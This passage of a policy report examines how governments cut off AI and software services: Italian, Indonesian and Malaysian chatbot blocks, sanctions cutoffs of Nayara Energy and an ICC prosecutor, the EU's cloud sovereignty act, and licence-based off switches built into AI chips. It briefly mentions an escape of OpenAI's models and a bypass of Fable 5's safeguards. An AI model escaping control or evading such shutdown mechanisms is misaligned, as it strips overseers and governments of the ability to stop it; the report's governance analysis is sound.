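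Article 20 of the 2023 rules gives the state internet regulator power over services from outside mainland China that break Chinese law or the rules themselves. The regulator can have other bodies act on networks inside China, so it does not need to send the foreign company an order or wait for it to cooperate.

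## National blocks on foreign chatbots

China's rules let its internet regulator cut off a foreign AI service without the company's help. Other countries have acted against foreign chatbots without an AI rule like this. Italy has used data protection law against several, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot.

| Block | Start | Who cut access | How long it lasted |
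|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Order of March 30, 2023 | OpenAI | Four weeks |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Order of January 30, 2025 | DeepSeek had already withdrawn its app, but its website stayed reachable | Accounts conflict |
| Grok in Indonesia | January 10, 2026 | The government | Three weeks |
| Grok in Malaysia | January 11, 2026 | The government | 12 days |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

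On March 20, 2023, a data breach affecting ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details was reported. Ten days later, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets a national authority limit or ban such processing. In its announcement, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), the Garante accused OpenAI of collecting data unlawfully and without informing people, and of having no age check for children.

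The order was about data, but OpenAI could hardly answer Italian users without processing their data, so it had to close the service to Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). The European Audiovisual Observatory records that OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself. Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI had to sort users only by location, not nationality, so users in other countries kept the service.

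The Garante's commissioners met OpenAI's managers by video on April 5. Six days later they set nine conditions, listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). If OpenAI met the first seven by April 30, the Garante would suspend its order. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models
- let people in Italy object to that use, whether or not they were ChatGPT users
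- let them have false statements about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased
- show the privacy notice to users before they registered
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data
- let users object to training on their own chats, if it claimed a "legitimate interest" in using them
- ask users their age and turn away those who said they were minors

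The other two conditions, which had later deadlines, were an information campaign in the Italian media and a plan for proper age verification that OpenAI had to begin carrying out by September 30.

ChatGPT returned on April 28. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain its model, and whether it had collected the training data lawfully remained unresolved. But OpenAI knew what it had to do and by when, unlike Anthropic when it received the Commerce Department's letter.

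### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. On January 28, the Garante sent the two companies that run it a request for information. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

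On January 30 the Garante found that the app was gone, but the website still worked for people in Italy who had already registered. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) concluded that the companies were offering their service in Italy and had to obey the GDPR. The Garante found several violations: the companies had not answered its main questions, their privacy policy was incomplete and only in English, they had no representative in the EU, and they stored users' data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. It used the same article as in 2023, but this time the ban was "definitive" and set no conditions for the service's return.

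It's unclear how well Italy's ban on DeepSeek has worked. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (March 2026) describes the ban as continuing and DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market, but ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* says the service returned after the company made data protection commitments.

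Another Italian regulator's actions suggest that Italians could still use DeepSeek. In 2025 the competition authority, the AGCM, investigated the company under consumer law and described its web chat as accessible from Italy since November 2023. It closed the case in December 2025 after DeepSeek promised to give users better warnings about false answers, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. That promise would make little sense if DeepSeek had no Italian users, so the ban may still be formally in force while the website remains accessible.

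The ban also covered only the two companies' own service. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an Italian firm could run one on its own machines without sending any data to China.

### The blocks on Grok

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images, many of which circulated on the social network X. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI notices on January 3 and 8 demanding effective safeguards. The regulator restricted access to Grok on January 11, according to Media Selangor's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* (2026).

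Indonesia had acted a day earlier. Its initial findings were that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornographic images from photos of Indonesian residents, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Communications minister Meutya Hafid called such images a serious violation of human rights, VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok* reports.

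Indonesia and Malaysia could both draw on general laws about online content. A 2020 Indonesian ministerial regulation provides for blocking online services that carry prohibited material, and Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998 prohibits obscene content. Both governments acted without waiting for xAI to cut off its own users. States that block a service directly normally do so through the internet providers they license.

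Malaysia announced legal action against X and xAI on January 13 and met X's representatives on January 21. It lifted its restriction on Grok two days later, after X "confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

Indonesia announced a conditional return on the weekend of January 31. X had promised in writing to strengthen technical protections, restrict some features, enforce its policies better and set up an incident response procedure. The official in charge, Alexander Sabar, said this commitment was "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process", according to Marketech APAC (2026).

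Neither block could fully protect the people in the photographs, because a user in another country could still take a picture of an Indonesian woman from her public profile and use Grok to make an image of her undressed. Only xAI could prevent that, by changing the system for everyone.

Two later cases are narrower than a national block. Florida's authorities asked a court in September 2026 to block ChatGPT over safety concerns, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Florida authorities ask court to block OpenAI’s ChatGPT over safety issues* (2026). In October, the Swedish government blocked ChatGPT and Claude only on its staff's computers, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026).

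### What Italian programmers lost in 2023

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could measure what happens when people lose access to a chatbot. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied about 8,200 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared the change in Italian programmers' output after the ban with the change among programmers in Austria and France, who still had ChatGPT.

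The study reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only programmers who listed an employer or other organization. On an average day about 2.4 percent of them published a release, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Three other measures of their activity showed no significant change, nor did any measure for programmers who listed no affiliation.

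The two economists have since replaced the paper that reported the 50 percent figure with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which uses data on more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison and relies on broader measures of output. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian work. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers did slightly worse at routine tasks such as fixing reported bugs. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to repair, though the data can't rule out that it simply distracted them.

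Both versions found that Italians looked for ways around the ban. Many searched for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. In the 2023 paper, Google's 100-point index of VPN searches was 52 points higher on the first working day than the estimated level without the ban. Over the week, it averaged about 21 points higher. Use of harder-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides where users are, rose by 9 to 10 percent. The economists had no data on how many people used a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

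These results are a poor guide to the effects of a block now. The study covers only the first days of the ban, when ChatGPT was four months old and people mostly used it by typing questions into a window. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, also stayed available in Italy. Today's models make far fewer coding mistakes, so beginners would be less likely to gain from losing them. Many companies have also built models into their software, as some of Anthropic's customers had done with Fable 5. A programmer can start using a VPN in a few minutes, but a bank would be reluctant to route its customer service through one to evade a government order.

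The harm from a block would depend heavily on which other chatbots were still available. If a country blocked one chatbot, most users could switch to a rival, probably more easily than in 2023. Blocking several leading models at once would do much more harm than the study measured.

### Market access as bargaining power

A block leaves the system running everywhere else, so it is useful to a market state mainly as leverage. The company loses customers every day the block lasts, and the state can offer to restore access to them in return for changes. This worked best against OpenAI, which wanted to operate in Italy and had promised to obey the law. Some of its concessions applied well beyond Italy. For example, it gave all European users a form to keep their chats from being used for training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

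The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI made such changes because a regulator compelled it to, not because of a fine. The timing supports this, since the changes came within weeks of the ban and the fine came 19 months later. But the forum is wrong to include an age verification system among the ban's immediate results. OpenAI at first had to add only a gate that relied on the age users entered, and the Garante was still asking for real verification when ChatGPT returned.

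DeepSeek had much less to lose. It has no offices outside China, according to the AGCM, and it told the Garante that it was not in the Italian market. The threat of exclusion from that market was therefore weak, and Italy would have trouble collecting a fine in China.

X had users in both Indonesia and Malaysia and gave assurances quickly. It was also under growing scrutiny elsewhere, so the two blocks were probably not the only reason. Malaysia's announcement relied on X's own confirmation that the safeguards were in place, and a government that gives up its leverage in return for a promise needs a way to check later that the promise has been kept.

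A national regulator can also lose leverage over a foreign company once the company opens a subsidiary in another EU country. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, which under the GDPR made Ireland's regulator the lead authority for its continuing cases. In November 2024 Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's early months. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdiction alone, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The ruling did not concern the 2023 ban. The GDPR still lets a national authority act alone in an urgent case, but only for up to three months.

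A regulator may not need to block a chatbot if the company behind it has a subsidiary in the regulator's country. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on the public posts of EU users. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month without anyone losing access to the chatbot.

### Law enforcement or censorship

These blocks can be defended as ordinary law enforcement because a company serving a country's residents has to follow that country's law, wherever its servers are. Customs officers can likewise stop foreign toys that break safety rules. None of the four blocks targeted political opinions. Malaysia sent two formal notices before its block, and OpenAI and DeepSeek could challenge the Garante's orders in court. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) cites experts who said government action over Grok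 was probably inevitable because such images had become so easy to make.

Some of these decisions can be criticized for how they were made. On the mailing list of Nexa (2023), an internet research center in Turin, the lawyer Carlo Blengino noted that the Garante's president had signed the ChatGPT order alone, citing exceptional urgency without explaining it. The full board ratified the order on April 8, after Italians had been without the service for a week.

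The wording of the grounds for a block also matters. Malaysia's regulator objected to sexual images made without consent and also to "grossly offensive" ones, a phrase that a government could apply to a cartoon of its prime minister. Indonesia can reconsider Grok's return at any time, which gives X a reason to remove lawful material that officials might dislike. A chatbot also differs from a dangerous toy in that people use it to find information and to write. Kreitmeir and Raschky called the Italian ban censorship in the title of their first paper, though they accepted that its purpose might be to protect privacy.

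On balance, the ChatGPT and Grok blocks look more like law enforcement because of their stated reasons and short duration. The DeepSeek order is harder to defend on procedure, because the Garante imposed a definitive ban two days after its first question and before finishing its investigation.

All four measures were broader than the problem, though much narrower than shutting down a country's whole internet. Indonesians who used Grok for tasks such as translating letters lost access because other people were using it to make pornography. A government that blocks a foreign chatbot through internet providers can hardly avoid this, because providers can block a service's addresses but generally cannot see what users ask for over an encrypted connection. Only the company can switch off one feature in one country. A government could therefore first order the company to disable the feature by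 a deadline, and block the whole service only if the company refused.

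## Sanctions that cut off foreign customers, and Europe's search for alternatives

Unlike a national block, which keeps a foreign service away from a country's own residents, sanctions can cut off customers abroad. When a government puts a foreign person or company on a sanctions list, suppliers under its law stop serving that customer, wherever the customer is. In 2025, an Indian oil company lost ordinary office software after the EU sanctioned it, and so did an international prosecutor in The Hague after the US sanctioned him. The same laws bind companies that sell AI.

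### Nayara Energy and its two suppliers

Nayara Energy runs India's third-largest refinery and about 6,600 filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it. On July 18, 2025, the EU adopted new sanctions against Russia that included Nayara, citing Rosneft's stake and the refinery's role in earning Russia oil revenue. Within days, Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft's email and meeting software and to company data stored with Microsoft. A Reuters story in Business Recorder dates the cutoff to July 22. ThePrint gives July 28, which is less plausible because Nayara announced its lawsuit that day.

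Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, where it argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend its services, and that Microsoft was applying EU law in a country where it had no force, according to *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025). By July 30, when the court was due to hear the case, Microsoft had restored everything. The company said it was in "ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity", according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara announced that the court had decided in its favor, and the trade publication WorldECR headlined its story *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). But the service was already back, so the judge apparently never had to rule on whether EU sanctions excused the suspension.

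The outage lasted about a week at most, and Nayara's staff kept in touch through Rediff, an Indian email provider. The refinery also cut its output, but mainly because ship owners wanted to end their contracts and the company was running out of fuel storage. By late September its sales were recovering with government help, according to Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025).

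Nayara had less success with SAP, a German company whose software it used for invoices. Nayara argued that its contract was with SAP's Indian subsidiary and that EU sanctions did not bind the subsidiary. The subsidiary replied that it could not provide the service without its German parent. Its lawyer told the court that SAP officials would end up in a German jail if they restored the service, according to Bar and Bench's *Nayara Energy and SAP India*. Judge Amit Bansal heard the case, *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr* (2025), on September 23. The court refused to order SAP to resume service while the case was pending, according to Outlook Business' *Indo-Russian Oil Refiner Nayara Seeks to Restore SAP Software Services*. The dispute was still before the court in March 2026, according to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*.

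An Indian court can pressure an Indian subsidiary, but it can't protect employees in Germany from prosecution there. This may be why Microsoft and SAP behaved differently. Microsoft is American and could perhaps find a way to serve Nayara without its European staff, while SAP provided its support from Germany.

### The prosecutor's email

On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that led to sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Khan had obtained an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

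Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft repeated the denial but added that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. On February 10, 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told the British House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's access, according to the transcript in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

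According to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026), Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate. The correction followed reports that the company had warned the court it would lose its service entirely, including email, unless it disconnected Khan, its sanctioned prosecutor. If those reports are right, Microsoft's first denials were literally true but misleading. The company never suspended its service to the court, but only because the court gave in and disconnected Khan.

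By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned ten more of the court's officials. Americans who provide any of them with technological services risk up to 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, published by the news site Justice Info. The rules are so broad that the court's supporters struggle to tell what counts as a service, and suppliers may cut off more than the law requires.

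The prosecutor's office depends on American companies for more than email. It stores and analyzes evidence with software from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract, and it keeps evidence with another company in Boston. Staff reportedly made backup copies in case Microsoft had to stop working with them. In September 2025 Reuters reported that Trump was considering sanctions on the entire court, which would forbid American companies to serve it. The next month the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company that Germany's interior ministry founded. Justice Info found that the court was still using Microsoft products during the changeover.

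### How a listing disconnects a service

Nobody has produced an EU order telling Microsoft to disconnect or reconnect Nayara. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, explains how the cutoff could happen without such an order. An EU sanctions listing freezes a company's assets and forbids anyone under EU law to make funds or "economic resources" available to it. According to the European Commission's guidance, "labour and services can be considered as economic resources". The ban also covers European subsidiaries of foreign companies. A global provider whose European staff or machines help run a service may therefore be breaking the law each day it keeps serving a listed company.

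Christakis slightly overstates the rules when he writes that they treat all services as economic resources. Under the guidance, services can count, but not all of them necessarily do. This uncertainty still gives a provider reason to suspend service, because its employees may face prosecution if it wrongly continues, whereas wrongly stopping risks only an angry customer and perhaps a lawsuit over the contract.

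American sanctions lead to the same caution. When the Treasury blocks a person or company, American firms cannot legally do business with them without a government license. In October 2019 the software company Adobe announced that it would end its services to all of Venezuela because of an executive order, but it obtained a license within weeks and stayed. The exemption for "informational materials" might cover a chatbot, but few AI companies would risk a criminal case by relying on it.

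For sanctions, the answers to the five questions about shutdown powers are unusual. A government chooses the target, but the provider decides which services to cut. The evidence concerns the customer's ownership or conduct, not whether the service is dangerous. The target can challenge its listing in that government's courts, but a dispute over the service itself is a contract case against the provider, as it was in Delhi. Service can return if the government delists the target or grants a license, or if the provider's lawyers change their minds.

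The Nayara case shows that the EU can use sanctions to cut off customers abroad whenever they depend on a company with European staff or a European parent. European politicians mostly discuss this as an American power. Sanctions by other governments can also cut off companies in Europe. Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank that the EU had not sanctioned, went bankrupt in April 2022 while it was still solvent. Britain and the United States had sanctioned its Russian parent. Other banks then blocked its accounts, and many of its technology suppliers said they could not continue serving it.

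An EU listing reaches fewer digital services than an American one, however, because European companies supply relatively little of the world's cloud computing or advanced AI. Christakis also stresses that governments have rarely caused cutoffs of core digital services, and that the past cases were narrow. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, by contrast, named no customer and reached every foreigner at once.

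### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission had proposed its answer on June 3, 2026, nine days before that order. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said one aim of the package was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 percent of that market.

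The act would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels" and have public authorities buy services at the level their work requires. The table lists each level's main requirement, as summarized in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, and the foreign interference that could still interrupt a service at that level.

| Level | Main requirement | What could still interrupt the service |
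|---|---|---|
| 1 | The infrastructure is in the EU | An order to the provider's foreign parent |
| 2 | The provider demonstrates independence from non-EU countries | An order to a foreign parent, if the safeguards fail |
| 3 | The provider meets EU criteria for ownership, control and staff | The loss of foreign chips, models or software updates |
| 4 | The provider has full control of its supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU | Very little, if any provider can meet the requirement |

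The levels are the most contested part of the proposal, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Virkkunen has suggested that American providers would struggle to reach the strictest ones because US law can compel them to hand over data they hold abroad. But they might still qualify for level 3, because the Commission could recognize providers from selected non-EU countries under certain conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

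Each member state would decide which parts of its public sector need which level, so two countries could give their tax offices quite different protection. The purchasing rules would not bind private companies, so a business that had built Fable 5 into its software would have been no better off in June. Even a level 3 cloud might only rent access to an American model, in which case an order to the model's maker could still stop that part of the service.

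American providers have responded with products they call sovereign clouds. Amazon says its European version can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Microsoft has promised to fight suspension orders in court and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cutoff and give customers grounds to challenge it. But they can't override a sanctions order, which takes precedence over any contract.

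The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. In February 2025 it announced a plan to raise €20 billion from public and private sources for "gigafactories", very large computing centers for training AI models. The plan could give researchers and companies computing capacity that doesn't depend on American providers, but it is small next to what the American companies spend. Milward told the Commons committee that Microsoft had recently committed about £23 billion to Britain alone.

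The act was still a proposal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

### What allied leaders asked for in June

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France shortly after the June order, joined by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Chavez, some allied leaders reportedly discussed a channel for "trusted partners", through which approved governments and companies could regain access to Anthropic's models, and EU officials later made a similar request. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe and the United States "use each other's trusted technology" and that she looked forward to working with the Americans on AI.

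France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, wrote on social media that France could not rely on tools from foreign powers and had to use its own AI models. The country's domestic intelligence agency had decided to replace Palantir, an American data analysis company, with a French supplier.

The summit's pledges on AI were voluntary and dealt mostly with children's safety, cybersecurity and biotechnology. The idea of a trusted channel had no visible effect on Washington's first step, which restored Mythos 5 only to organizations in the United States. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, which removed the immediate need for a channel.

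Such a channel would protect only those whom Washington trusted at the time. Schoemaker observes in *The Off-Switch Problem* that Canada had assumed its closeness to the United States would shield it, but it lost access along with everyone else.

### Building domestic systems

Two days after the June order, Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a country can't control its access to a model it doesn't own. She reasons that an American company may sincerely promise to serve India forever, but it has to obey an American order. If India holds the model weights and the machines that run them, no foreign official can end the service with a letter. Kohli heads an alliance of Indian start-ups, some of which would presumably benefit from public spending on Indian AI, but that doesn't weaken this argument.

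Cost weakens the case for domestic alternatives. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, concludes that almost no country could control everything AI needs. The supply chain runs from minerals and electricity through chips and data centers to models and skilled people, and a few countries or companies dominate several of its parts. Most governments that build their own models have more modest goals. Singapore launched a project with about $52 million to develop models for Southeast Asian languages, not to rival the most capable ones. Brazil has planned to spend roughly 23 billion reais on AI through 2028, part of it on supercomputers.

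If every country built its own system, each would pay for the same research, data centers and security work, with fewer customers to share the cost. Tanner and colleagues warn of "AI islands" with incompatible standards, where companies have to adapt their products for every market and governments may end up with computing centers that few people use. Christakis adds that an isolated system would still need updates, security information and certificates from abroad, so the same legal conflicts would return. It might also be less secure, because its operators would get fixes for newly found flaws later than everyone else.

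A government can gain some independence without much of this expense by running an open-weight model on machines at home, where, as Schoemaker notes, nobody can switch it off from abroad. The country still depends on others for the next version and for chips.

How much a government tries to protect also matters. A country can keep a modest local model ready for its hospitals and emergency services in case of a cutoff, and go on using better foreign models for everything else. Replacing foreign models across the whole economy would cost far more and would leave many users with a weaker product every day, to protect them from a cutoff that might never come.

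### Managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", which means accepting that a country will rely on others and reducing the most dangerous dependencies. For each layer of the AI supply chain, a government would ask whether a disruption there would stall the other layers, whether it could improve its position within about three to five years, whether real alternatives exist, and whether contracts or technical design could limit the damage. It would then spread its purchases among suppliers and insist on common technical standards, so that its systems could work with more than one supplier.

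The practical argument for this approach is strong. A hospital that can switch to another model within an hour can cope with losing its first supplier to a flood, a bankruptcy or a sanctions order, and it can use the best products on the market until then. Schoemaker, who favors a similar policy, argues that governments have to require easy switching through procurement and competition rules, because established suppliers profit from making it hard to leave.

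A second supplier is a weak backup if it answers to the same government as the first. Three American companies hold about 85 percent of Canada's cloud market, according to figures Schoemaker cites. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to an OpenAI model, but if the Commerce Department had restricted every leading American model, a contract with a second American company would have been useless. A proper backup has to come from a supplier based in another country. For the most demanding work, that may mean accepting a less capable model or buying from China, which also has powers to shut down AI systems.

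Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both institutes behind the report, which states that donations did not influence its findings. Its advice to keep buying from abroad suits those companies. But the evidence that a few firms dominate chips and cloud computing is easy to check, and the donors would be unlikely to want it publicized.

### Limits on cutoffs among democracies

Christakis and Chavez, both writing in the law and national security publication Lawfare, want to restrain the sanctions power itself. Christakis proposes a framework open to democracies in the G20 and the OECD, two groups of large or wealthy economies. Its members would agree on how sanctions apply to digital services, set up quick contact between their authorities, keep essential and humanitarian services running, and give affected customers a fair procedure. He models it on principles that OECD countries have agreed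 on for government access to data held by private companies.

Chavez thinks Washington should start by limiting its own power to cut off allies. It would need a specific reason, such as sanctions evasion, the passing of technology to banned users, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and it would try milder steps before a full cutoff. AI for essential public services would keep running even in an emergency. An order against a whole model, like the one in June, would have to be as narrow as the danger allowed. He would write these terms first into deals under a federal program that promotes AI exports, and later into law.

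The American government has limited itself before. In 2000 it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and in 2007 it decided to build future satellites without the ability to do so. This is the most encouraging precedent because the government gave up the ability as well as the practice. A legal power is harder to give up this way. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Chavez accepts that a promise about cutoffs could disappear just as fast unless Congress made it law.

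An agreement would cost little and would let allies keep the most capable models, but negotiating one could take years. The EU and the United States began negotiating an agreement on electronic evidence in 2019, and the talks had stalled when Christakis wrote in September 2025. The exception for emergencies could also be used so broadly that the rule had little effect. American officials regarded the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards as urgent, and under Chavez's scheme the government invoking the exception would presumably also be the first to judge whether there was an emergency.

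The three approaches would have changed the recent cutoffs in different ways:

| | Nayara, 2025 | Khan's email, 2025 | Anthropic's models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic systems | Indian software would have kept running, but ship owners could still have left | A court running its own email could have kept his account open | Foreign users would have kept a local model, probably a weaker one |
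| Managed interdependence | Staff could have moved sooner to a supplier with no European ties | The court could have refused Microsoft's demand and switched | Users could have switched, unless the order covered other American models |
| Agreed limits | The EU might have had to clarify beforehand whether email was covered | Probably nothing, because the United States meant to isolate him | Allies might have had notice and a narrower order, unless Washington declared an emergency |

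Agreed limits work best against accidental harm, such as a sanctions listing that disconnects more than the government intended. They offer little protection to someone a government is deliberately trying to cut off, who needs a supplier outside that government's reach. A country could also combine the approaches by keeping a local model for its hospitals, buying everything else from several suppliers, and negotiating for notice of any cutoff.

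### Whether a domestic system only moves the switch

A government that replaces foreign AI services with domestic ones can shut them all down with one order, and its residents may have fewer foreign services to turn to. Schoemaker warns that a domestic model that is as hard to leave as the foreign one has "merely changed the flag" on its users' dependence. Tanner and colleagues add that some governments use the language of sovereignty to justify surveillance and censorship. A journalist in such a country may be safer with a service that her own government can't shut down.

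In a country with independent courts and real elections, the move makes whoever can shut off the service more accountable to the people who depend on it. Danish patients had no vote over the US Commerce Department's decision in June, but they could vote against their own government if a Danish minister disconnected the same service. The minister would also have to deal with the hospitals that stopped working.

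This does not protect foreign customers of a domestic system from sanctions imposed by the system's home country. If an Indian refinery worried about American sanctions moved its records to a new European cloud that met every requirement of level 4, it would be less exposed to American sanctions but more exposed to European ones. SAP's lawyer has already described the consequences of such exposure to an Indian court.

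The ICC's change of software shows that a foreign government's power over a customer depends on who runs the software as well as on the supplier's nationality. OpenDesk comes from a German public company, but it is open source, so the court can run its own copy on its own machines. If the court does so, Germany could still stop supplying updates, but it couldn't close the prosecutor's account.

An open-weight AI model offers a Brazilian hospital the same protection. Unlike email software, though, another copy of the model could help criminals in Brazil attack American power stations, and the United States would have to ask Brazil to find the attackers' machines.

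## Off switches inside exported chips

A hospital in Brazil that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't depend on a foreign AI company, but it still needs processors. The most capable ones come mainly from American companies such as Nvidia. Several researchers have proposed building an off switch into these chips. Each chip would work only while it held a valid license, so whoever signs the licenses could stop a chip in any country by refusing to renew its license.

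This would let the country that sells the chips shut down AI systems even where it is not the home, host or market state. If the United States controlled the licenses, it could stop a French company's model from running in France for French users.

### How a licensed chip works

The idea, called offline licensing, goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and to work by Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that a chipmaker could add by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. A more secure design followed from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which puts the lock into the circuits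 themselves. It works like this:

1. When the chip is turned on, its allowance is zero and it cannot compute.
2. Thousands of small circuits on the chip, called security blocks, each generate a long random number to use only once. The owner passes these numbers to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each number with a secret key and sends back the result, which is the license.
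4. Each block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip. If the signature is genuine, the block increases its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops the small part of the chip it controls, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data.

The chip is designed to stop unless someone keeps renewing its license, because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a smuggled chip that is offline in an unknown place. An owner cannot reuse an old license, since each one matches a single random number. Taking the chip apart wouldn't help a thief forge licenses, because the public key can check signatures but not create them. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks that enforce the license without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of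 an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

### How long a data center would keep running

The sample license in Petrie's 2024 design lets one chip run for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's work. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, the license would last about 6.8 days.

Suppose every chip in a data center in Chile starts a new license at noon on June 1, and an American regulator refuses all renewals from noon on June 4. If the chips run constantly, the date they stop depends on how many unused licenses the owner has saved:

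| Unused licenses per chip | When the chips stop | Time since the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | June 8 | 3.8 days |
| One | June 15 | 10.6 days |
| Four | July 5 | 31 days |

A regulator could limit such stockpiling by demanding proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. The 2025 design makes stockpiling harder still, because a license works only for the random number the block is waiting to have signed. In both designs, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current license. Chile could therefore stop chips with no licenses in reserve by briefly cutting their power, and they would not start again without the regulator's approval.

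Shorter licenses would make a refusal to renew take effect sooner, but a broken network connection could then stop lawful users too. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore the connection or bring in new licenses on a storage device. That delay makes the lock too slow for an emergency like the escape of OpenAI's models in July. It is better suited to stolen chips, or to an operator that defies a shutdown order for weeks.

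Like the shutdown of a whole data center, the lock stops everything running on a chip, not just a dangerous model. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models or tasks, but has not designed such a version.

### What engineers have built so far

Some of the parts needed for an off switch already exist. Nvidia's H100 checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature before it starts, and it has counters that record how much work it does. Companies have also restricted how customers can use chips they have bought. Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021, and Intel has sold processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays for them.

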